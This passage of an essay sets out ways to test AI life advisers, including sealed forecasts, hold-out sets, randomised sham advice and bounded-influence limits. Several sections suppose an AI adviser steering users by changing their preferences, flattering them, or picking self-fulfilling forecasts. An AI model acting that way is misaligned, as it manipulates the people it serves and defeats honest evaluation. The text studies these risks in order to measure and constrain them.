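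A larger hold-out set gives a more accurate score, but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate the best size by adding up the costs to both groups. Let N be the total number of patients and n the number held out. Let k₁ be the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost for a patient whose score came from n held-out patients. The total is

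k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Aspirin reduces the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors want to give it only to the women most likely to benefit. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated a best hold-out size of 10,271, or about 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. Another method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases hardly differed (8,172 and 8,164). They recommend erring on the large side, since outcomes can worsen faster when the group is too small than when it is too large. They didn't have the original patient data, so they based part of the calculation on synthetic data.

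A simple case shows what the best size depends on. Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the average cost with unlimited data and a measures how much a shortage of data matters. The total is then lowest when n is about

√(aN / (k₁ − c)).

Quadrupling the number of patients would only double the hold-out set needed, so a big service can hold out a small share of its users. The formula also needs a figure for k₁ − c, the amount a good score helps the average patient. Clinical trials have shown that the pre-eclampsia score helps, but nobody has a comparable figure for an untested career adviser. If its advice does no good, k₁ equals c and people lose nothing by being held out. A new adviser could therefore start with a large no-advice arm and shrink it if the advice proves useful.

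### Forecasts about the option people didn't take

A hold-out set works well for predicting a patient's risk under ordinary care, because every held-out patient gets ordinary care. But an adviser has to forecast what will happen under each of two options, and each person takes only one of them. The sealed-forecast test therefore checks a forecast about B only on people who chose B unprompted. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that their oracle has the same limit, because asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the system erases the answer.

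Suppose 40% of people in the no-advice arm move to the new job, and 85% of them endorse the move. Suppose also that only 35% of those who stay would have endorsed the move if they had made it.

| People | Share of the arm | Would endorse B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B unprompted | 40% | 85% |
| Chose A unprompted | 60% | 35% |
| Everyone, if assigned to B at random | 100% | 55% |

The tester sees only the 85%, so an adviser that forecast an 85% chance of endorsing B for everyone would look perfectly calibrated. But its forecast would be 30 points too high on average and 50 points too high for the people who stayed, who are the ones whose decisions could change if the adviser recommended B.

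Training an adviser on sealed forecasts has the same weakness. If the adviser is rewarded for its forecast about B only when someone chooses B, its best forecast is of whether that person would endorse B after choosing it unprompted. If a company used that forecast to recommend B to people who would otherwise stay, it would lack a prediction of whether they would endorse B after being advised to choose it.

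The test can also miss cases where the adviser does know someone better than they know themselves. Suppose a woman gives herself a 30% chance of being glad she moved, and the adviser gives her 80%. If she stays because of her low forecast, nobody finds out whether she would have been glad to move. Yet the adviser's claim to know her better matters most when she is about to turn down something she would have liked.

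People's own forecasts can look too optimistic for a similar reason. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of endorsing either option, but her forecast for each is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Her forecasts are right on average, but if she takes whichever option has the higher forecast, the forecast for her choice will average 75%. In a large group of such people, 70% would endorse their choice, against an average forecast of 75%. The tester might conclude that they were naturally overconfident, when they had been more likely to choose an option they overrated.

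### Why honest forecasts need some chance

Researchers who study how to pay experts for forecasts have found the same gap. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option and a decision-maker then picks one. Nobody can score forecasts about the rejected options, so Hanson suggested cancelling those forecasts.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how this can reward lying. A manager wants to hire one of two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert agrees about the second developer but thinks the first has a 70% chance. If the expert says so, the manager still hires the second developer, and the expert earns nothing because the market's forecast for the second was already right. If the expert pretends that the second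 developer is incompetent, the manager hires the first, and the expert earns money for improving the forecast for the first.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being taken. An expert earns the same whatever it says about an option that has no chance. When every option has some chance, the market can correct for unequal chances by dividing each score by the probability that the decision-maker would take that option. If the decision-maker takes an option that had a 5% chance, for example, the expert's score for it is multiplied by twenty. The expert's expected reward then doesn't depend on which option the decision-maker favours, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision.

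Sealing the adviser's forecasts also prevents the adviser from steering the person. But sealing gives the adviser no reason to be accurate about options the person is certain to reject, and it gives the tester no way to check those forecasts.

The same weighting could close the gap in the example above. Suppose 1,000 people each agree to a 10% chance of getting the option they did not prefer. Of the 400 who prefer B, 360 take it and 306 endorse it. Of the 600 who prefer A, 60 take B and 21 endorse it. A plain count gives 327 endorsements from 420 people, or 78%. Dividing each group's endorsements by its chance of taking B gives 306/0.9 + 21/0.1 = 550 endorsements for the full 1,000, which is the correct 55%.

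The drawback is that 60 people move to a job they would have turned down. Even then, the estimate of 35% for people who preferred to stay would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Lowering the 10% would move fewer people but make the estimate less certain. Chen and colleagues find a similar trade-off in decision markets, where giving the less favoured options a smaller chance of being chosen raises the maximum the market might have to pay out.

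Few people would let a lottery decide their career. Levitt found volunteers for a coin toss, but many of them ignored the result. A tester could look for choices where lotteries already exist, such as training courses with more applicants than places, or use decisions with lower stakes. Sham advice, a recommendation picked at random, would push people less hard than a lottery, but they could no longer serve as the group that gets no advice. With a lottery, though, people may like the option they get less than if they had chosen it.

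Two other proposals avoid the lottery. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a decision-maker can ask a single expert only for a recommendation and set the reward so that the expert does best by naming the option the decision-maker would most prefer. Their proof assumes that the expert can affect the result only by influencing the decision. A career adviser could also change how the person judges the result, so rewarding it for later endorsement would again give it an incentive to change what the person wants. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast a proxy for the result instead. For a career adviser, the tester would first have to find a proxy that tracks how people judge an option they haven't tried.

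### Controls who ask another chatbot

People in the no-advice arm may ask a different AI about their job offer. If 30% of them do, and the conversation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to endorse their choice, endorsement across the whole arm rises by 3 points. An overoptimistic adviser would then look more accurate than it is. The problem is worse if both advisers run on the same underlying model, because people in this arm may then hear nearly the same forecast that was sealed.

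Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against erasing one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle. The first might predict this and forecast what will happen once people have read the second one's answer. Holtman notes the same problem if people turn to a second oracle whenever they see a blank screen. A good career adviser might likewise learn that people without its help will ask a rival, and correctly forecast how they will feel afterwards. Its forecasts would then be about people who had taken a rival's advice, rather than people who had taken none.

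The tester can ask people not to consult another AI about the decision, keep the time between the forecasts and the choice short, and ask afterwards whom they consulted. The tester should keep everyone in the main comparison and report how many consulted an AI. Removing those people could bias the comparison, because they may have been the most uncertain in the group. If many did consult an AI, the tester has compared this adviser with the advice people can get elsewhere, which is worth knowing but doesn't answer the original question.

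Advice can also spread between people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. One remedy is to have separate doctors treat those patients. Someone testing career advice could put couples and close colleagues in the same arm, so that people who get advice don't pass the adviser's reasoning to a partner or colleague in the no-advice arm.

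### People who drop out

People who get no advice have little reason to answer a survey six months later. Suppose 400 people in the no-advice arm moved, 300 of them answer, and 255 of those endorse the move. That is 85% of those who answered, but the figure for all 400 could be anywhere from 64%, if everyone who didn't answer regrets moving, to 89%, if they all endorse it. The tester should report that range as well as the 85%.

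Missing answers can also bias the comparison between the two forecasts, even though both concern the same people. If people who regret their choice are harder to reach, the more optimistic forecaster will seem more accurate. Paying people for the final interview would help, as would offering to show them the adviser's forecast after they give their verdict.

### Withholding advice

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding scores from some people looks ethically doubtful, but argue that a hold-out set limits the harm to the people in it, while not having one can leave everyone with worse scores. That argument is strongest when going without a score does little harm, and they accept that a hold-out set should not be used where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

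Withholding advice is easier to justify when the AI career adviser is new, because nobody knows yet whether its advice helps. The tester can explain the random draw in advance, let people leave at any time, and offer everyone the adviser's help after the final interview. People who get no AI advice can still talk to friends, family or a human careers adviser, as they would if the AI did not exist.

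It would be wrong to run the same test on people who might be in danger, such as someone deciding whether to leave a violent partner, so the tester should screen them out before the draw. An adviser may also notice a danger that the screening missed, for example that the new employer appears to be a fraud. The tester should decide beforehand which dangers a person must be warned about immediately, and have someone outside the trial check the adviser's notes for them. People who are warned have heard from the adviser, so the tester should report their results separately and say how many there were.

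## Comparing personal advice with random and general advice

A no-advice arm shows how much difference advice makes altogether, but not which part of the advice made the difference. Suppose 80% of people who hear from a career adviser later endorse what they did, compared with 60% of people who hear nothing. The 20-point difference may not all come from how well the adviser knows its users. The people who got advice also got a push to decide, and some reasons to remind themselves of when things went badly. They may also have learned something useful about jobs in general, which a leaflet could have taught them.

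Drug trials face much the same problem, because patients can feel better simply for having been treated, so researchers give some of them a dummy pill. A tester can similarly give some people sham advice, which is picked at random but worded and presented like personal advice. The tester can give another group impersonal advice, which is the recommendation that would suit most people, chosen without using information about the recipient.

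### A trial with four arms

The tester again recruits people who are deciding whether to stay in their job (A) or accept an offer (B), then randomly assigns each person to one of four arms.

| Arm | What the person receives | What picks the option |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | |
| Sham | A letter about her situation | Chance |
| Impersonal | A general letter | What suits most people |
| Personal | A letter about her situation | The adviser's view of what suits her |

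All four arms use the same written questions, sealed forecasts and six-month interview as the sealed-forecast test. Before the draw, the adviser also records which option it would recommend to each person, and the tester seals that too. The letters give a recommendation and reasons but no percentage, so people have no number to try to match.

The sham letters must be as good as the personal ones, or the trial would partly measure the quality of the writing. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Before the draw, the adviser could write two letters for each person, one arguing for A and one for B, both using her answers. The tester can then show some of these pairs to outside readers and ask which option the adviser really favours. If they guess correctly much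 more than half the time, the letters need more work. Some of the difference may be impossible to remove, since there is often more to say for the option that suits her.

People should know before they join that their recommendation may be chosen at random. This will probably make them less likely to follow any of the letters, but it affects all three groups that receive one. The screening also has to identify anyone for whom one of the options would be plainly harmful. People who have almost decided are a smaller problem. When participants in the coin-toss study said they were very likely or very unlikely to make a change, Levitt told them they seemed to have made up their minds and let them leave or continue.

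### Where the twenty points come from

Suppose the trial produces these invented results.

| Arm | Endorse the option they took | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| Sham | 74% | 14 points |
| Impersonal | 76% | 2 points |
| Personal | 80% | 4 points |

Letters with a random recommendation account for 14 of the 20 points. Recommending the option that suits most people adds 2, and personal advice adds the other 4. The adviser's knowledge of the individual may account for less than 4 points, because only the personal letter mentions the recipient's details, and people may be readier to trust advice that seems to be about them. It may account for more if the personal touch puts people off. A tester can remove this doubt by adding the same details to the general letter, so that the two letters differ only in how the option was picked.

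A small gain doesn't prove that the adviser knows little. Even if it knew exactly what suited her, this table would show no gain if she would have chosen the same option without advice. The sealed forecasts in the no-advice arm measure what the adviser knows, while the four arms together measure how much that knowledge helps the people it advises.

### What random advice does to people

Persuasion may have raised endorsement by more than the 14-point difference between no advice and sham advice, because sham advice also leads some people to choose the worse option, which lowers endorsement.

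Suppose each person is better suited to one of the two jobs, and 70% of people pick that job without advice. Suppose also that 75% of people who take the better job endorse it, as do 25% of those who take the worse one. Endorsement in the no-advice arm is then 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%, as in the table.

Suppose that 40% of people do whatever their letter recommends, and the rest choose as they would have done anyway. A random letter recommends the better job half the time, so the share of people who end up in it falls from 70% to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62%. If the letters changed nobody's judgement, endorsement would fall to 56%. Endorsement in the sham arm is 74%, so the letters must have raised it by 18 points by changing people's judgement.

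If the other letters also raise verdicts by 18 points, all four results follow from how often each kind of letter recommends the better job.

| Arm | Letters that recommend the better job | People who take the better job | Endorse, if letters changed no verdicts | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Sham | 50% | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Impersonal | 60% | 66% | 58% | 76% |
| Personal | 80% | 74% | 62% | 80% |

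The impersonal letters leave more people in the wrong job than no letter does, yet they raise endorsement by 16 points. The personal adviser identifies the better job for 80% of people, compared with 70% for people choosing by themselves, so the superior-knowledge claim is true in this example. But only 40% of people base their choice on a letter, so the adviser raises the share of people in the better job by only 4 points. That improvement accounts for 2 points of the 20-point rise in endorsement under the personal adviser, and the other 18 come from having received a letter.

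A tester would see only the last column, and other assumptions would give the same four figures. For example, the sham letters may help people who can't decide by making them choose, in which case part of the 14 points is real help. Records could help to distinguish that from people taking a rosier view of the same job. The tester could check how many people in each arm had started looking for another job.

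### People who ignore their letters

The example assumed that people follow good and bad letters equally often. In practice, they will probably throw away some letters that seem wrong for them, so more people will follow personal advice than sham advice. Comparing only the people who followed their letters may then seem fairer. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people.

| | Sham | Personal |
|---|---|---|
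| Took the recommended option | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these who endorse it | 90% | 85% |
| Took the other option | 500 | 200 |
| Share of these who endorse it | 58% | 60% |
| Share of the whole arm who endorse what they did | 74% | 80% |

Among people who followed their letters, sham advice looks better than personal advice. People followed a sham letter mainly when it happened to recommend something they already wanted, while some people who had doubts also followed the personal letters. The tester should therefore compare everyone assigned to each arm, as before, whether or not they followed their letter. This comparison also counts against an adviser whose letters nobody follows.

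### How many people the trial needs

Testers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the endorsement rates in two arms are p and q, the number of people needed in each arm is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

| Comparison | Endorsement rates | People needed in each arm |
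|---|---|---|
| Personal with none | 80% and 60% | 80 |
| Personal with sham | 80% and 74% | 770 |
| Personal with impersonal | 80% and 76% | 1,680 |

A company could therefore demonstrate the 20-point gain with 160 people, but it would need more than 3,000 to test whether personal knowledge contributed anything. With 80 people in each of the four arms, it would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the 4-point gap between personal and impersonal advice, so finding "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the two work equally well.

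These figures are for people who answer the final survey, so the tester has to recruit more. Levitt collected only 8,159 six-month surveys from 22,511 coin tosses, partly because the study ended before some participants were due to receive theirs. At that rate, the tester would need more than 4,600 recruits in each arm to get 1,680 answers.

The sealed recommendations can make the trial much smaller. The general rule and the adviser will often pick the same option, and if the letters share a style, people for whom the picks match get equivalent letters in the impersonal and personal arms. If the picks differ for a quarter of people, the whole 4-point gap must come from that quarter, so the gap among them is 16 points, for example 82% against 66%. Detecting it takes about 115 such people per arm, which means recruiting about 460 people per arm instead of 1,680. The tester can identify these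 people in both arms because the adviser recorded a recommendation for everybody before the draw. The other three-quarters serve as a check. If they endorse their choices more often in the personal arm, the cause is something other than the choice of option, most likely the wording.

### Personal advice and a chat about hobbies

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2025, has something like the personal arm and a partial version of the others. Participants first answered sixteen questions about the area of life they had chosen, such as whether they were overdue for promotion. Chance then put each person in one of nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed a problem with GPT-4o, and the researchers varied three things about its instructions:

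- whether they stressed safe professional practice
- whether they asked for specific, actionable advice
- whether they included the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

The ninth condition was the hobby chat. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

| Result at follow-up | Discussed a problem | Discussed a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
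| Followers' extra rating for feeling better, on a five-point scale | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' extra gain on a combined well-being score | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. About 6 to 8% of people in every condition showed a clinically meaningful worsening in depression or anxiety, so the averages don't seem to hide a harmed minority.

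The chatbot also gave the hobby group advice, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, and most of that group said they had followed some of it. The trial therefore shows that advice about a problem was no better for well-being than a hobby chat that included some advice, but it can't show how either group would have fared without a chatbot. Nobody checked whether people had followed the advice, and some may have misremembered.

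Personalisation was the only one of the three variations that clearly affected how many people followed the advice. When GPT-4o had the person's details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and the data were compatible with a difference of anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percentage points. Well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher with the personalised chatbot than with the non-personalised one, though no higher than in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details made the advice more feasible and useful, and that a chatbot with memories of hundreds of conversations might have a larger effect.

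The non-personalised advice still drew on personal information. The chatbot's instructions included the question each person had chosen to discuss and their answer to it, and the person then talked to the chatbot for 20 minutes. The 4 points therefore measure the effect of giving background facts to an adviser that already had information about the person's problem. They measure whether people acted on the advice, not whether they were later glad they had. Personalised advice may have suited people better, or it may only have sounded more suitable. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow the advice if the chatbot had flattered them, though flattery has nothing to do with whether the advice suited them. A sham arm, in which GPT-4o used the same personal details to argue for a randomly chosen suggestion, would have helped to separate these explanations.

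### Five days with a personalised chatbot

In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial focused on personalisation. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version had no information from outside that day's conversation. A memory version received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values.

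People noticed the personalisation, rating both personalised versions nearly a point higher than the control on a seven-point scale for seeming to know them and tailoring answers to them. But they felt no closer to these versions and found them no more useful or competent. All three chatbots' ratings on these measures rose over the days, so an adviser can come to seem wiser through familiarity alone.

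After the first session, people who had used a personalised version were less willing than the control group to act on its advice, by 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 for the survey version on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. That can't explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember on the first day. A better explanation, given in a footnote to the study, is that both personalised versions had different instructions from the control. If those instructions changed the chatbot's manner, then manner alone can change people's willingness to act on advice by a third of a point. A tester who gave personal and impersonal advice in different styles could therefore mistake an effect of style for an effect of knowing the person.

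In a separate task after the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip, with suggestions from an assistant. People who had spent the week with the memory version accepted somewhat more of the assistant's plausible suggestions than the control group did. The analysis was exploratory, and the result could be due to chance. Remembering someone's relationships can't improve a chatbot's ideas about paperclips, so if the effect is real, it comes from familiarity or trust.

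The trial also found no significant difference in how much people regretted sharing information about themselves with the AI. On a seven-point scale, regret was 0.14 points (0.13 standard deviations) higher with the survey version than with the control, and 0.08 points (0.08 standard deviations) higher with the memory version. The researchers did not ask whether people regretted following the AI's advice or were glad of what they had done. People answered on the last day, before most of them could have seen the results of any advice. The trial was also too small to rule out a slight effect on regret. The researchers planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.13 would take about 930.

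This trial compares a chatbot that had background information with one that had only the day's conversation, much as the UK trial did. Everyone in it got advice, so it can't show the effect of getting advice compared with getting none.

### An adviser that knew nothing

Levitt's participants knew that the coin had no information about them. Two months later, about 63% had still followed the toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was over 67% for less important decisions, such as going on a diet or getting a tattoo, and 56% for important ones. A toss in favor of change made people 25 percentage points more likely to report a change, and 11 points more likely on important decisions. The coin had about the same influence on men and women, old and young, and rich and poor. By the six-month survey, the 25-point effect had shrunk to 21 because some of the changes it prompted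 would have happened later anyway.

To estimate what a change did for people's happiness, Levitt divided one difference by another:

(happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

Heads means that the coin recommended a change. The division corrects for the many people who ignored the coin. At two months, the estimated effect across all decisions was close to zero. At six months, making a change raised happiness by about 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, and for important decisions the gain was about one standard deviation. Quitting a job and ending a relationship both had large effects. However, the estimates for individual decisions are imprecise, and the underlying differences in happiness between the heads and tails groups are small. Because heads made people only about 21 percentage points more likely to have changed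 by six months, a gain of 0.48 corresponds to a happiness gap of about 0.1 points between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails.

The published version of the study also measured endorsement. For decisions of all kinds, Levitt found that people whose coin toss came up for change were substantially more likely to say that they had decided correctly and would make the same choice again.

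Like the analysis of the Wisconsin bail hearings, Levitt's division assumes that a recommendation affects outcomes only by changing what people do. That is plausible for a coin, though someone who quits because of a coin toss may blame herself less if things go badly. With an AI adviser, this assumption could cause a large error. In the example with four arms, personal advice raised endorsement by 20 percentage points and the share of people in the better job by 4 points. Dividing the first figure by the second would imply that the better job raises a person's chance of endorsing it by 500 percentage points, when the true figure was 50.

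Other objections concern who took part and who answered the follow-up surveys. Most participants came through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and were willing to let a coin help with a decision they found hard. Levitt accepts that the coin would probably have influenced other people less. It is less clear that the effect on happiness would differ, although people who put off decisions too long may gain more than others from being pushed to decide.

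About 30% of participants named a friend or relative whom the researchers could survey to check some of their answers. At two months, participants said they had followed the coin 61.4% of the time, while their friends put it at 58.0%. By six months the gap was smaller and the friends' figure was the higher one, so there was little sign of systematic lying. According to the friends' answers, 86% of people who had followed the coin completed the survey, compared with 80% of those who hadn't. Levitt estimates that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. It would be a more serious problem for the happiness result if contented people were especially likely to reply after getting heads. The friends' answers gave no sign of that, but there were too few of them to check the effect on happiness directly.

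Everyone in the study got a coin toss, so it has no equivalent of the no-advice arm. But it compares two opposite pieces of random advice, so it is a better guide to what impersonal advice should be than the judgments of people who moved without being prompted. An adviser that told every participant to change would have done better than the coin. If a career adviser usually recommends the new job, it has to do better than a rule of always recommending the new job before its makers can credit its record to knowledge of the people it advises.

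## What can still be tested once advice has been acted on

A tester has to arrange sealed forecasts and random letters before anyone hears the advice, and most people who ask an AI about their lives are not in a trial. If the woman with the job offer wasn't in one either, a tester who arrives after she has endorsed the move may find that the advice has already influenced all the remaining evidence.

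### Why there may be nothing left to test

Her answer is V(B,B). No interview can recover V(none,B) or V(none,A), the verdicts she would have reached on each job without advice, because she would have to estimate them using the judgement that the adviser may have changed.

Even a full set of verdicts might not show that the advice was good. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts from a common kind of argument. Someone choosing between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a modest one that leaves time for her family may realise that she will be glad if she takes the second, and conclude that she should. This looks sensible, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could use the same argument to conclude both that she should have one now and that she should wait. If she has one now, she will love the child and be glad she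 did it, and if she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited.

Harman argues that the girl can still choose wrongly, even though she will be content either way. Her life will go much better if she waits to have a child, and she can see that now. Her later gladness is reasonable, but it depends on love for a particular child, whom she doesn't love yet.

Harman thinks beliefs differ from preferences. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so there is a case for treating a better-informed future self as an expert on them. Reasonable preferences, however, change with the people we love and the character we have acquired. So after six months the woman is a good authority on how the new firm treats its staff, but a less certain one on whether she should have joined it. Harman extends the argument to someone who joins the army reserves, becomes tougher and more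 respectful of authority, and comes to value those traits. Many jobs change people in a similar way.

Asking the person advised how glad she is of her choice doesn't help much. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She will be intensely glad of the child if she has it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she doesn't.

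The same problem arises with nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a patient, Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. He will choose whichever option his doctor recommends if the doctor stresses what he could lose by choosing the other, and he will be equally content either way. His later contentment therefore can't show which advice was better.

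In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard gives no single answer for experiences that transform a person's life, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that looking at welfare directly may settle some of these cases, although it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

Advice can still fail the standard. Sunstein points out that if a redesigned cafeteria steered a woman towards salads and she disliked them, the nudge would fail. Later rejection can therefore be better evidence than later endorsement. Suppose 95% of people endorse a move that suited them and 85% endorse one that didn't. Someone's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the move suited them by only 95/85, or about 1.1, while a rejection divides those odds by 15/5, or three.

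### Asking her both before and after

An obvious fix is to require her approval at both times. Pettigrew (2022) uses an invented case in *Nudging for changing selves* to show why this isn't enough. A man is deciding whether to adopt a child, and the numbers represent how much he values each possible life.

| When he judges | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
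| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

He prefers parenthood before and after adopting, so he would approve of a push towards it at both times. But after adopting he would value his life at 12, when he would have gone on valuing it at 120 if he had not adopted.

Pettigrew's solution is to average the values of a person's present and future selves. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying childless scores 120. Staying childless scores higher with any weight above about 7% on the future self.

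This catches an adviser that leads people into lives they will value little, but it works less well against one that manufactures enthusiasm. Suppose the woman values her old job at 12 and the new one at 8. With the same weights, the new job comes out ahead if the adviser can get her to value it at more than 24 once she is there, whether or not the job deserves it. Pettigrew also accepts that people often haven't settled how much weight to give their future selves, and an adviser could influence that too.

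### Asking only about the world without the advice

Perhaps the tester should estimate how people would have judged the options without the advice, and ignore what they say after receiving it. The counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, follows this approach.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to forecasts that assume the person never learns the answer. Reading such a forecast makes its assumption false, and if the reader's reaction affects the outcome, the forecast describes a situation she isn't in. A woman who wants to know whether she will be glad of the new job needs a forecast that accounts for her having read it.

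That is a good objection to giving people such forecasts, but a weaker one to using them in tests. The tester wants to know whether the adviser understood the woman before it influenced her, and so should look at what would have happened without the advice. The practical difficulty is that she has already had the advice, so the tester can't observe this directly.

### Taking away the adviser's choice of forecast

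Heitzig would rather accept the influence and remove the adviser's freedom to use it selectively. In his example, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would prove accurate once announced, though 80% is unstable in the same way as the 60% forecast in the bank-run example.

The AI cannot use accuracy to choose among the three. Heitzig worries that any other rule for choosing could become a way for the AI to steer the world towards outcomes it favours. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities instead.

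Let C be the set it reports, and let f(C) be the chance of success once people have read C. A natural requirement is that f(C) should lie within C. But the set containing only 10% meets that requirement, as does the set containing only 90%, so the AI would still have to choose. The useless answer "somewhere from 0% to 100%" meets it as well. Heitzig therefore asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

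C′ is any part of the answer that a reader might fasten on, including nothing at all. Whichever part she acts on, the resulting chance must be in the reported set, and the set must contain no other values. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such answer exists. Apart from a technical complication about limits, the AI can build it up as follows:

1. It starts with the chance of success if it declines to answer, which is 40% in Heitzig's worked version.
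2. It adds the chance that would result from announcing 40%, which is about 31%.
3. It adds the results of announcing every other combination of the values found so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears.

The answer runs from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because reactions that start from 40% lead downwards. Heitzig also describes an even-handed version that must include every self-consistent forecast, which gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. Either rule leaves the AI nothing to choose, but part of the discretion passes to the designer, who has to pick the rule.

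A forecast of 10% to 90% would be hard to prove wrong and would hardly show that an adviser knew the woman well. She would at least learn from it that the outcome depends heavily on what she hears. Heitzig proves that the range shrinks to a single number if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. A narrow range is therefore a bolder claim, and a tester could check it by announcing different figures from that range to random groups of people.

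The method needs an estimate of what would follow from every possible announcement, but people react only to the one they hear, and Heitzig leaves open how to get the estimate. It also requires an estimate of what happens if the AI declines to answer, which brings back something close to the world he called the wrong one. And because the method governs only the forecast, an adviser could report a careful, honest range and still steer the woman through its recommendation, its choice of facts or its compliments.

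### Measuring her change against a baseline

Another approach is to allow some influence and judge how much it has changed her. That requires deciding whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for an AI whose user's preferences can change. Four of them show the range of difficulties.

| Preferences that judge the result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she ends up with | The adviser can succeed by changing them |
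| Those she started with | The adviser may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the AI | The adviser gets no credit for helping her improve on them |
| All those she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only course that passes |

A survey after six months uses the preferences she ends up with, but switching to her original ones wouldn't make the adviser harmless. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him at it after he had come to hate it. The demanding rule in the last row requires the AI to do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every self the person might become. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight goals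 either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the influence instead of looking for a perfect goal. They call this bounded influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between the average preferences of people who use the adviser and the average under some baseline. The adviser must satisfy two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t.

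B limits the total influence over the whole period, and δ limits the gap at any one time. Suppose a tester asks people every month how much advancement matters to them compared with security, on a scale from 0 to 100. The no-advice arm stays at 50, while advised people average 52, 55, 58, 58, 58 and 58. The gaps add up to 39. If B is 40 and δ is 6, the adviser stays within B but exceeds δ in the third month, when the gap reaches 8.

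Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If an adviser made half of its users 20 points keener on advancement and the other half 20 points less keen, the average gap would be zero. A tester should therefore also look at how widely people's answers spread.

The result also depends on who chooses the baseline. If people who saw a human careers adviser ended up at 56, a company could compare its users with them and report a gap of 2 points instead of 8. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open, suggesting that minimal intervention may suit some settings and that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong when a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. For example, a woman whom employers have always passed over may have learned to want little from work. If an adviser raised her hopes, the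 change would count against its allowance even though it did her good.

A test of whether the adviser knows the person better than she knows herself has to use no advice as its baseline. Whether the adviser's influence was acceptable is a separate question. She has a better claim than the company to choose the comparison for that question, provided she chooses it before hearing the advice. Staying within the limits of acceptable influence wouldn't show that the adviser knew her, because an adviser with nothing useful to offer could do the same.

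### Facts the adviser can't talk into being

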